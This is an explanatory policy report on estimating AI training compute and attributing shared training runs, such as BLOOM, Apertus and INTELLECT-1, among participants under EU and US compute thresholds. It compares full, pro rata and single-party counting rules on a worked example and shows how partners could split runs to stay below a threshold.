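# Attributing compute in AI training runs shared by several parties

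## How training compute is measured and why rules count it

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. The European Union and several American states use it to decide which models or developers fall under stricter rules, and researchers have proposed that cloud companies use it to decide how closely to check their customers. These rules are easiest to apply when one organisation trains one model on chips that it owns or rents. But some training runs involve several organisations. One may pay for the chips while another writes the code and keeps the finished model. If a rule depends on how much compute an organisation has used, someone has to decide whose total includes the shared run. The whole run could count towards every participant's total, be divided among them, or count towards only one participant's total. Almost nobody has written on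 this exact question, so most answers have to be inferred from laws and proposals on related questions.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP per second would be the car's speed. Totals for large models have more than twenty zeros, so people write them as powers of ten, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much compute.

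Developers estimate the total in one of two ways, both of which appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, puts utilisation between 20% and 60% for language models.

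One of the Commission's worked examples is an unnamed language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation. Multiplying 370,000 hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, 989 trillion FLOP per second and 0.5 gives about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the Commission writes 6.5 × 10^23).

Utilisation is the uncertain number in this formula. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models with that name, applied the Commission's method to about 88,000 chip-hours on the newer B200. At full theoretical speed, those hours would come to 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Using utilisation figures measured on a smaller model, the report estimated 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming a flat 30% would have given about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half that estimate.

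The second method ignores the hardware and starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that it learns from. Erben and colleagues explain where the six comes from. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of six. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which uses 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

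This shortcut suits dense language models, which use every parameter to process every token. For models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count. Very long training texts add work that the formula leaves out, though usually not much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the shortcut and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. They report that the hardware and parameter methods typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses. The Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%.

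The hardware formula can be applied to separate parts of a shared run and the results added together. The Commission tells developers to do this for each period with a constant number of chips, and the same arithmetic would work for each organisation's data centre. The parameter formula doesn't use the number of chips. It gives one figure for the whole model, with no way to divide that figure among the people who paid for the model. Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues discuss this difference.

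Definitions of training compute also differ in what they include. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses "training compute" only for the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large general dataset, and notes that no agreed standard exists. The Commission's total for the largest models is broader. It includes later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of any larger model that the new one learns to imitate. Two participants in the same run could therefore report different totals even if both counted correctly.

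### Why regulators use it

Regulators would like to know what a model can do, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Compute can be estimated before training starts, because a developer that has planned a run knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, or how many parameters and tokens. EU law relies on this. According to the European Commission, a provider must notify it within two weeks of a model crossing the higher European threshold, or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders such as cloud companies can potentially check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that a threshold mostly catches organisations with money because high compute is expensive.

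Compute also roughly tracks capability. More compute reliably reduces a model's error in predicting text, but its effect on practical tasks is less regular. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper limit of finished models' scores on each task for a given amount of pre-training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, tested how close the link is by estimating the training compute of models from their benchmark scores alone and comparing the results with the known figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is poor for measurement but tolerable for a filter whose thresholds are a factor of ten or a hundred apart.

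The main objection is that developers now gain a good deal of capability in ways that add little or nothing to the count, such as brief training in step-by-step reasoning or extra computation each time someone uses the finished model. A model below a threshold can therefore match models above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used ten thousand times as much compute to produce its answers.

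This has weakened the case for compute thresholds without producing a replacement. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (autumn 2025) found that raw training totals were becoming a worse proxy but remained useful for identifying which models deserve scrutiny. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) similarly described thresholds as necessary but not sufficient, and called for controls on how people run models as well.

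### The thresholds

Three figures matter for joint runs.

| Training compute | Where | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, Commission guidelines | A model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as a general-purpose AI model. Its provider owes documentation and a copyright policy. |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, AI Act | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its provider must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. |
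| 10^26 operations | California, New York and Illinois | A person who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" with duties under state law. |

Neither European threshold is absolute. The Commission does not consider a model above 10^23 general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and the provider of a model above 10^25 may argue that the model lacks the capabilities the law presumes it has.

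The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the example above falls just short of the lowest threshold, and *Thomson* lies between the first and the second. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25. The first in its data to pass 10^26 was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The American threshold has therefore applied to few models so far. Attribution starts to matter because an organisation that could not afford a run of that size alone might manage one with partners.

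### Checks on cloud customers

Many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, which can ask who they are and what they will use the chips for. Finding this out is called customer due diligence. Banks have long had to do it to catch money laundering, under the name "know your customer", and several authors want to extend the practice to cloud computing.

Close checks on every customer would be costly and intrusive, so the proposals base them on how much compute a customer uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments require large cloud providers to check users who exceed set compute thresholds, and to refuse that much compute to anyone they have not verified. This in effect creates two tiers of due diligence. A scheme with more tiers might require only a name and a means of payment from small customers, add a statement of purpose above some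 volume, and add a report to the regulator above a higher one.

A scheme like that needs a running total for each customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a provider could keep one by multiplying chips, seconds, peak speed and utilisation, as in the Commission's hardware method. Under the proposal, providers would report each customer's total twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls, or to accredited auditors. Providers would also share information with each other, because a customer could otherwise split its work among several of them and appear small to each. The total covers everything the customer ran, so it may include the everyday use of finished models as well as training.

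No general scheme that sets tiers of due diligence by customers' compute appears to be in force. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still listed them as not enacted in its most recent entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a March 2025 copy of the text. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (June 2026) also describes customer checks at cloud providers as a proposal, one that critics consider incompatible with privacy rules.

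The United States does have one volume trigger in force, and it works differently. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other places. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to roughly 760 H100s. Total processing performance measures chip speed, weighted by the length of the numbers the chip handles.

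This trigger is based on computing capacity. At half their peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, but the trigger applies even if they run only for an afternoon. It also combines the access of all such companies at a data centre, or at several linked ones, instead of keeping a total for each customer. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, whose tiers classified countries rather than cloud customers.

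### Counting for a model and counting for a party

The two European thresholds use a compute figure to classify a model. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the 10^25 threshold whether one company supplied all the chips or five universities pooled theirs. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer merges existing models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts toward the new model's total. The guidelines' annex on counting makes no exception for weights that somebody else trained. The authorities still have to identify the provider, but they do this by looking at who developed the model and put it on the market, so they never need to divide the FLOP among the contributors.

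A compute figure can also classify a party, such as a developer or a cloud customer. The figure is then the organisation's running total across jobs and models. Suppose two companies each rent half the chips for that run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a stricter due diligence tier begins at 1.5 × 10^25. Neither company reaches the tier if its total includes only its own half of the run, but both do if each total includes the partner's half as well. Measuring the run or each company's share more accurately would not settle which total is right.

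The American state laws combine the two by applying the 10^26 threshold to a model and the legal status to a person who trained it. When several organisations took part in the training, somebody has to decide which of them trained the model. Wherever a duty depends on what a party has used or trained, there must be a rule for attributing a joint run to the parties.

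## Who does what in a joint training run

A company that trains a model alone pays for the run, writes the code and keeps the weights. In a joint run, different organisations do these things, and whoever writes a rule for attributing the compute has to decide which of these roles matter.

### Seven roles

The list below comes from the cases that follow, not from a statute. Somebody has to:

- pay for the run, either in money or by giving away computer time;
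- own the machines (the owner may leave another body to operate them);
- hold the account, meaning the contract or allocation that lets someone use the machines;
- write and run the training code, and so decide what the chips compute;
- supply the data;
- decide on release: whether to publish the weights, sell access to the model or keep it private;
- hold the weights, since anyone with a copy can run or alter the model.

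Some of these roles have an obvious measure, such as chip-hours for an owner or money for a funder. The others are harder to convert into FLOP. An organisation that supplied a tenth of the data did not necessarily use a tenth of the compute, and if two organisations each keep a copy of the weights, each has the whole model rather than half of it.

### BLOOM

BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022, is probably the best-documented joint run. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) traces it to talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets; Stéphane Requena of GENCI; and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI owns the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, and IDRIS, the computing centre of the national research organisation CNRS, operates it. Jean Zay had close to 2,700 GPUs, the chips most developers use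 to train models. The talks soon turned to a language model of around 100 billion parameters, and the BigScience project began in January 2021 as a request for a large grant of computer time.

BigScience grew far beyond its founders. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper on the model, reports that more than 1,200 people registered and that hundreds contributed directly to something the project released. The participants came from 38 countries, worked in 30 groups on subjects ranging from data collection to law, and made decisions by consensus. BigScience stated on the model card, the information sheet that accompanies the weights, that all collaborators were volunteers or had an agreement with their employer.

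The French state provided the computer time for the main run. GENCI allocated that time to the BigScience Workshop, so the collaboration, not Hugging Face, held the nearest equivalent to a cloud account. Hugging Face provided storage for the whole project, plus compute for development and for part of the training of some smaller BLOOM models. CoreWeave, a cloud company, and EleutherAI, a research group, donated compute for many of the tests. In *Training cost estimate*, an edit to the model card, Le Scao valued the training, including preliminary experiments, at $2–5 million of cloud computing.

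The run used 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with 32 more in reserve in case of failures. One copy of the model filled 48 chips, according to BigScience (2022), so the machine trained eight copies side by side on different text and synchronised them after every step. Training began on 11 March 2022, took about three and a half months and used 1,082,990 GPU-hours, equivalent to 384 chips running for about 117 days. Le Scao and colleagues credit Requena and Lavallée among the people who worked on the code and infrastructure, so the supercomputer's owner and operator helped with the training as well as hosting it.

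Le Scao and colleagues also give the inputs for the parameter method. The model has 176.2 billion parameters. The team had planned to train it on about 341 billion tokens, then added 25 billion tokens of repeated text after new research suggested that large models needed longer training. That makes 366 billion tokens:

6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The hardware method gives a higher figure of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 1,082,990 chip-hours at the speed BigScience reported, about 150 trillion FLOP per second per chip. Much of the gap probably comes from calculations that training software repeats to save memory, which a measured speed can include but the shortcut leaves out. By either method, BLOOM is above the lowest European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, and far below 10^25.

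Published figures for the training hours differ. GENCI reported in *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022) that training took the equivalent of 5 million hours of computation, almost five times the figure in the technical paper. Experiments may account for some of the difference. Le Scao and colleagues estimated that the final run caused about 37% of the carbon emissions from all of BigScience's computing, with trial runs and testing responsible for the rest. If hours were proportional to emissions, the whole project would have used about 2.9 million hours, still well short of 5 million. A rule that relies on the host's report could therefore count experiments as well as the compute used to train the finished model.

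BigScience published the weights on Hugging Face's site for free, under a licence with 13 restrictions on use, so the participants had no more access to the finished model than anybody else. Official accounts describe the parties' roles differently. Le Scao and colleagues write that BigScience coordinated the development, while GENCI credits Hugging Face with initiating the project and French public bodies with supporting it. In the same announcement, the head of CNRS calls it a public-private partnership. BLOOM is thus also an example of government and industry training a model together, in which the government supplied most of the compute and a company did much to start the project.

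### Apertus

Apertus is a newer public model with two versions. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, estimate that training the larger one took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about 17 times as much as BLOOM and two-thirds of the European threshold for systemic risk. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the shortcut gives a similar result, 6.3 × 10^24. Training the 8-billion-parameter version on the same amount of text adds roughly 7 × 10^23. A threshold for models applies to each version separately, but an organisation's running total would include both.

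EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich led the work and supplied the whole core team. Contributors came from six other academic institutions. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) granted the computer time on its Alps machine. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call this an underestimate because it omits failures and other overheads.

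CSCS provided the machines, and its engineers tuned the software and hardware so that the training code would run steadily on thousands of chips. It also had its own reason to want the run. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, describes the launch of Alps as the trigger for the project and presents Apertus as a chance to find out whether publicly funded infrastructure could handle AI work at the frontier. CSCS is a unit of ETH Zurich, so the host and one of the two lead developers arguably count as one organisation. Anyone dividing the compute would have to decide whether to treat them as one before working out the shares.

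Equipment suppliers also helped. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) credits HPE, which built the system, and Nvidia with technical support essential to the project's success. Some of that support dealt with faults in Alps itself, such as a bug in the software that controls the GPUs. Fixing these faults is closer to maintenance than to taking part in a training run, since any large user of Alps would have needed the same repairs.

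The project published the weights under a permissive licence in the name of the Swiss AI Initiative, the national programme it belongs to. As with BLOOM, the model carries the name of a collaboration that does not own the machines used to train it.

### Companies that develop a model together

Public projects tend to document who did what, but companies publish much less, as with Grok 4.5. SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and later renamed the AI business SpaceXAI. That spring it began working with Cursor, a startup that makes an AI coding tool. Cursor announced that its team would train models on Colossus, xAI's supercomputer, because a shortage of compute had held it back. According to Neowin's *Elon Musk's SpaceX aims for AI dominance*, the agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion for their joint work.

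SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor in June, and IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) expected the purchase to close in the third quarter. The two companies seem to have trained Grok 4.5, which came out on 8 July, while they were still under separate ownership. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) reported that the deal had yet to close, and Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary", although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as already acquired. Had the companies trained the model a few months later, the work would have been internal to one corporate group.

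The division of labour is only partly public. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that the model was trained on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. The handyai newsletter *Model Drop* reports that SpaceXAI and Cursor trained it jointly on trillions of tokens of data about how developers work, which presumably came largely from Cursor's users. It is less clear who wrote and ran the code. The Next Web's *SpaceXAI and Cursor could ship their first joint AI model* reports that Cursor's chief executive told customers his company had trained a model from scratch on Colossus, but he may have meant a model other than Grok 4.5. Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition* describes a Cursor model with about 1.5 trillion parameters, trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, but does not confirm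 that this was Grok 4.5.

Outsiders cannot estimate the training compute of Grok 4.5 by either of the usual methods. SpaceXAI did not publish the parameter count, and chip-hours cannot be calculated from "tens of thousands" of chips without the duration of the run. The launch material therefore does not show whether the run passed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The weights cannot be public, since the parameter count is secret. SpaceXAI presumably holds them, since it launched the model. It is unknown whether Cursor had its own copy before the purchase.

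Nvidia and the French developer Mistral AI have announced a project with a clearer division of roles. They plan to develop a base model together and train it on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's cloud service. The model is the first project of the Nemotron Coalition, whose members also include Cursor and the search company Perplexity, according to ITPro's *Nvidia targets open source interoperability with new model coalitions, agentic frameworks*. Nvidia says members will contribute data, evaluations and expertise for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. It also promises to share the model openly and base its own Nemotron 4 family on it.

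If the project goes as announced, Nvidia and Mistral will be the obvious participants in the main run. Whether the other members are also participants depends on the definition of training compute. A member that helped only with post-training would count as a participant under the Commission's broad definition, but not under one that covers only pre-training.

### Runs over the internet

BLOOM and Apertus were each trained on one supercomputer. Other joint runs combine machines in many places, with a different contributor supplying each site. Chips normally exchange data at every training step, but ordinary internet connections are far too slow for that, so developers let each site train its own copy of the model for a while. The sites then exchange summaries of how their copies have changed, average these changes and continue from the same updated model.

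An early large example is INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect organised in late 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days. Each site trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges with the others. The shortcut (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the lowest European threshold.

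Thirty contributors supplied the chips, although no more than 14 groups of eight H100s were running at once. Some contributors were companies, such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI. Many appear in the acknowledgements only under pseudonyms such as "kiteman", which makes it hard to say whose compute total should increase. The chips sat in no more than eight data centres at a time, so at least some contributors had probably rented them. In that case, one party paid for the chips and another owned them, even within a single small contribution. Prime Intellect wrote most of the software, coordinated the run and published the weights under its own name. Arcee AI supplied tools for the later refinement.

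As of March 2026, the largest run of this kind was Covenant-72B, in which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run used roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and slightly more than BLOOM. Prime Intellect had approved its contributors in advance, but anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips.

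Training went in rounds. Each participant took the current model, trained it for 30 steps on its assigned text and uploaded a heavily compressed record of the changes. A program called a validator tested a sample of these uploads to see whether they improved the model and selected the ones to use. All participants then downloaded and applied the selected changes, so everyone ended the round with the same new model. A blockchain network called Bittensor coordinated the participants, and the system rewarded them for their compute.

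This arrangement makes compute harder to count than it is on a single supercomputer. Lidin and colleagues deliberately kept slightly more participants active than they needed, so that a replacement was ready whenever somebody dropped out. In each round, some participants therefore did training work that never entered the model. Adding up everyone's chip-hours would include this work, but a figure based on the tokens that shaped the model would not. The contributors' totals could therefore add up to more than the model's compute, even without double counting.

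The contributors supplied compute but did not direct the run. The project's organisers, led by the company Covenant AI, chose the data and changed the training settings when progress slowed. They later fine-tuned the model separately and released the weights under an open licence. During the run, however, every participant had a complete copy of the model as it developed.

That is not true of all internet runs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) splits a single model across the contributors' machines, so that an ordinary contributor would hold only some of its layers. In the reported run, 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. This took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is small by current standards. The design matters more than the size, because Avraham and colleagues want such models to be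 collectively owned as well as collectively trained. If no contributor can run the model alone, a rule that assigns the compute to "the holder of the weights" does not identify any one party.

### Renting, investing and building data centres

A developer training a large model may rent chips from a cloud provider, pay for them with investors' money and rely on the manufacturer to repair them. If these relationships made a training run joint, almost every large run would count as joint.

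The cases suggest a workable test for who takes part in a joint run, though no test is settled. An organisation takes part if it does at least one of three things: gives money or machine time to that particular run without receiving a market price for it, helps to direct or carry out the training, or gets special rights to the resulting model. An ordinary cloud provider does none of these. It charges the same whether the customer's model succeeds or fails, and it has no claim on the weights. By this test, GENCI and CSCS took part in the runs they hosted, because they donated the machine time and their staff worked on the training.

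An investor usually isn't a participant in a training run either, because its money goes to the company, which decides what to train. Some cloud companies both invest in a developer and rent chips to it, as Amazon does with Anthropic. Doing both does not by itself make the cloud company a participant in the developer's runs. It would become one if, for example, it paid for a specific run in return for a copy of the model.

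The deal between SpaceX and Cursor is hard to classify. Doolpa's *xAI to Supply Tens of Thousands of GPUs to Cursor* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, describes a compute rental in which Cursor ran the training of its own coding model, Composer 2.5. That would make Cursor a customer. But IDC says the two companies were jointly training Composer on Colossus. The payment terms also fit a joint project better, because a customer pays for compute, whereas SpaceX, which owned the machines, had agreed to pay Cursor $10 billion if SpaceX did not buy the company. A regulator would need to see the contract, and perhaps a record of who worked on each model, to know whether there was one joint run, several, or a rental alongside a joint run.

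Covenant-72B raises the opposite problem, because a rule based only on who directs the training might classify its contributors as suppliers when they are better described as participants. Like suppliers, they received rewards for their compute and had little influence over the model. But they ran the training software themselves and held the model's weights during training.

Ventures that build data centres are a simpler case. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX announced Stargate in January 2025 to build computing infrastructure for OpenAI. Construction uses no training compute, so counting starts when someone trains a model on the finished machines. In Stargate's case, OpenAI does the training. The other partners provide money and facilities, and the announced structure gives them no part in the training. Stargate therefore appears to be a joint investment in capacity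 rather than a series of joint runs. The same reasoning applies to universities that share a supercomputer, such as the members of New York's Empire AI consortium, which the state's AI law exempts, because they can use the same machine for years without training a model together.

Whether training is joint could change from one run to the next. If Oracle's engineers helped train a model, or SoftBank received its weights in return for funding it, that run would be joint even though the others in the same building were not. Attribution therefore has to be done run by run, using the roles in the table below.

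| Role | BLOOM | Apertus 70B | Grok 4.5 | Nvidia–Mistral model (planned) | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | French state; some support from Hugging Face and contributors' employers | CSCS, through a grant of computer time | Probably SpaceX; exact split unknown | Unknown | 30 compute contributors | Contributors, who received rewards |
| Owning the machines | GENCI; IDRIS operated them | CSCS | Probably SpaceX | Nvidia's cloud service | Contributors or the firms they rented from | Contributors or the firms they rented from |
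| Holding the account | BigScience | Swiss AI Initiative | Unknown | Unknown | No single account | No single account |
| Writing and running the code | BigScience volunteers, with GENCI and IDRIS staff | EPFL and ETH Zurich, with CSCS engineers | SpaceXAI and Cursor; split unknown | Nvidia and Mistral | Prime Intellect wrote most of it; contributors' machines ran it | Covenant AI and collaborators wrote it; contributors ran it |
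| Supplying data | BigScience working groups | Project researchers, from open sources | Probably Cursor in large part | Coalition members, for post-training | Prime Intellect, from open datasets | Covenant AI, from mostly open web text |
| Deciding on release | BigScience | Swiss AI Initiative | SpaceXAI; Cursor's say unknown | Nvidia has promised open release | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI |
| Holding the weights | Public | Public | SpaceXAI; Cursor's access unknown | Public, if released as planned | Public | Public; contributors also held them during training |
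| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^24 | Unknown | Unknown | 6 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^23 |

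## The counting rules defined and applied to one example

Once a regulator knows who took part in a joint run, it needs an exact rule for how much of the compute to add to each participant's total. The closest model comes from statistics on scientific publishing, where a paper with authors at several universities raises the same problem. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) compares rules that credit the whole paper to every author, a fraction to each, or the whole paper to a single author, such as the first listed. Rules for compute can follow the same pattern.

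### The rules as formulas

Under every rule, a party's total is a sum over its runs:

party's total = sum over all runs of (fraction of the run that counts toward the party × FLOP used in the run)

When a party trains a model alone, the fraction is 1. The rules differ only in the fraction they use for joint runs:

- Under the full count, the fraction is 1 for every participant.
- Under the pro rata count, it is the participant's share of the run. The shares add up to 1.
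- Under the single-party count by weight holder, it is 1 for the party that holds the weights and 0 for the others.
- Under the single-party count by group, the regulator treats the group as a new party. The fraction is 1 for the group and 0 for each member.

The full count records whether an organisation took part, and the pro rata count records how much it contributed. *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (Egghe and Rousseau, 2025) draws the same distinction for research institutes. Its example is a paper with seven authors, four at one institute, two at another and one at a third. If each institute gets full credit for taking part, each counts one whole paper and the total is 3. If credit is proportional to the number of authors, the institutes get 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the total is 1.

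A pro rata count also needs a unit for measuring the shares. In Waltman and van Eck's example, one organisation gets 20%, 25% or 40% of the same paper, depending on whether the unit is the address, the organisation or the author. For a joint run, the unit might be chip-hours or money.

Statisticians and accountants already use versions of all these rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, uses a full count by country. It counts a model for every country where one of its authors works, and notes that this can count a model twice. In its count by sector, the report puts models that companies and universities developed together in a separate category, which resembles treating the group as a party. That category had five of the 95 notable models of 2025. For greenhouse gases, guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes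 one approach in which a company reports its equity share of a joint venture's emissions, and another in which it reports all of them if it controls the venture and none otherwise.

### Four organisations and one run

Suppose organisations A, B, C and D train a model together with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, contributing 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the compute respectively. B keeps the only copy of the weights. In the same year, A, B and C also train models alone. A stricter due diligence tier applies to anyone whose total for the year is above 10^26 FLOP. The numbers are invented, and the table gives them in units of 10^26 FLOP.

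| | A | B | C | D | Group | Sum | In the stricter tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own runs | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | – | 1.6 | – |
| Contribution to the joint run | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 | – | 1.6 | – |
| **Total under each rule** | | | | | | | |
| Full count | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 | – | 8.0 | A, B, C and D |
| Pro rata count | 1.14 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 0.16 | – | 3.2 | A and C |
| Weight holder | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | – | 3.2 | B |
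| Group as a party | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | The group |

None of the four would be in the tier without the joint run, and none is in it under every rule.

Under the full count, D enters the tier with a total of 1.6, ten times what it contributed. Any party that joins a run above the threshold enters the tier under this rule, however small its contribution. C made only the third-largest contribution to the joint run but has the highest total, because the run adds 1.6 to every party's total and C did the most training alone.

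The full-count totals add up to 8.0, but the organisations used only 3.2. The joint run appears in four totals, so the sum includes three extra copies of it. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports that critics often object to the same problem in publishing statistics, where full counting makes countries' publication counts add up to more than the number of publications in the world. A cloud provider choosing a tier for one customer can ignore this, since it has no reason to add customers' totals together, but a government that added the totals to estimate national training compute would get too high a figure.

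Under the pro rata count, C enters the tier and B does not. C had already used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP on its own, so it needed to contribute just over 0.1 × 10^26, or 6.25% of the joint run, to cross the threshold. B had used only 0.2 × 10^26 and would have had to contribute more than half of the run. The rule measures an organisation's total contribution to training, whether to one very large model or several small ones. C can therefore face stricter checks without having any model above 10^26 FLOP, while B avoids them despite having the jointly trained model, which used 1.6 × 10^26.

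Pro rata results also depend on how the partners measure their shares. If they split the joint run equally, each gets 0.4. A's total falls to 0.9 and C's rises to 1.3, so only C is in the tier. Errors in the compute estimate for the joint run can also change the results, even within the European Commission's 30% margin. If the run took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 25% less than estimated, A's pro rata total would be 0.98 and A would be outside the tier. The same correction would not change anyone's tier under the other rules.

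Counting by weight holder puts only B in the tier, although B supplied less than a third of the compute. A contributed the most, but its total is the same as if it had stayed out of the joint run. The partners can also move the whole 1.6 to someone else by agreeing that they will keep the model. If D kept it, D would enter the tier with 1.6 and B would drop to 0.2.

If the group counts as a party, the group is in the tier and the joint run adds nothing to its members' totals. Any member could still rent chips for its own work under the lighter checks.

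### Three requirements that conflict

A regulator might reasonably want three things from a counting rule:

- Adding up: the parties' totals sum to the compute they really used.
- Equal treatment: partners who play the same part in a run have the same amount added to their totals.
- No escape: when a run is above the threshold, the partners cannot all stay out of the tier by bringing in more partners.

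No rule for assigning the compute to the partners can meet all three. The proof below does not come from the literature on compute thresholds.

Suppose that n partners play identical parts in a run of F FLOP and train nothing else. The stricter tier begins above a threshold T, and F is greater than T. Equal treatment requires the same amount x for each partner. Adding up requires n × x = F, so

x = F / n

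As n grows, x shrinks. Once n is at least F / T, x is at or below T, and no partner is in the tier. A rule that prevents this must either treat some partners differently or assign the partners amounts that do not sum to F.

If a run uses 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, two equal partners are enough to keep each share from exceeding the threshold, because each contributes 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A run ten times the threshold needs ten equal partners, each exactly at the threshold.

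A single customer can use the same arithmetic by dividing a run among cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of compute providers in regulation, calls this "structuring", a term from money laundering, and argues that a well-chosen threshold makes it difficult. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above the compute used for today's models, the customer would need more than ten providers to stay below it. This is less of an obstacle for joint runs, which can have more than ten contributors. INTELLECT-1 had thirty compute contributors, although it was far too small to reach any of these thresholds.

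### Escape without new partners

Partners may be able to stay out of the tier without recruiting anyone. In the example, if A shifted 0.14 of its contribution to D and C shifted 0.22, A and C would each have a pro rata total of exactly 1.0, and D would have 0.52. Nobody would be in the tier, although the run and the partners would be unchanged. More generally, partners who can choose their shares freely can keep everyone out whenever their combined room below the threshold is at least as large as the joint run. Here the room is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 2.4, and the run is 1.6.

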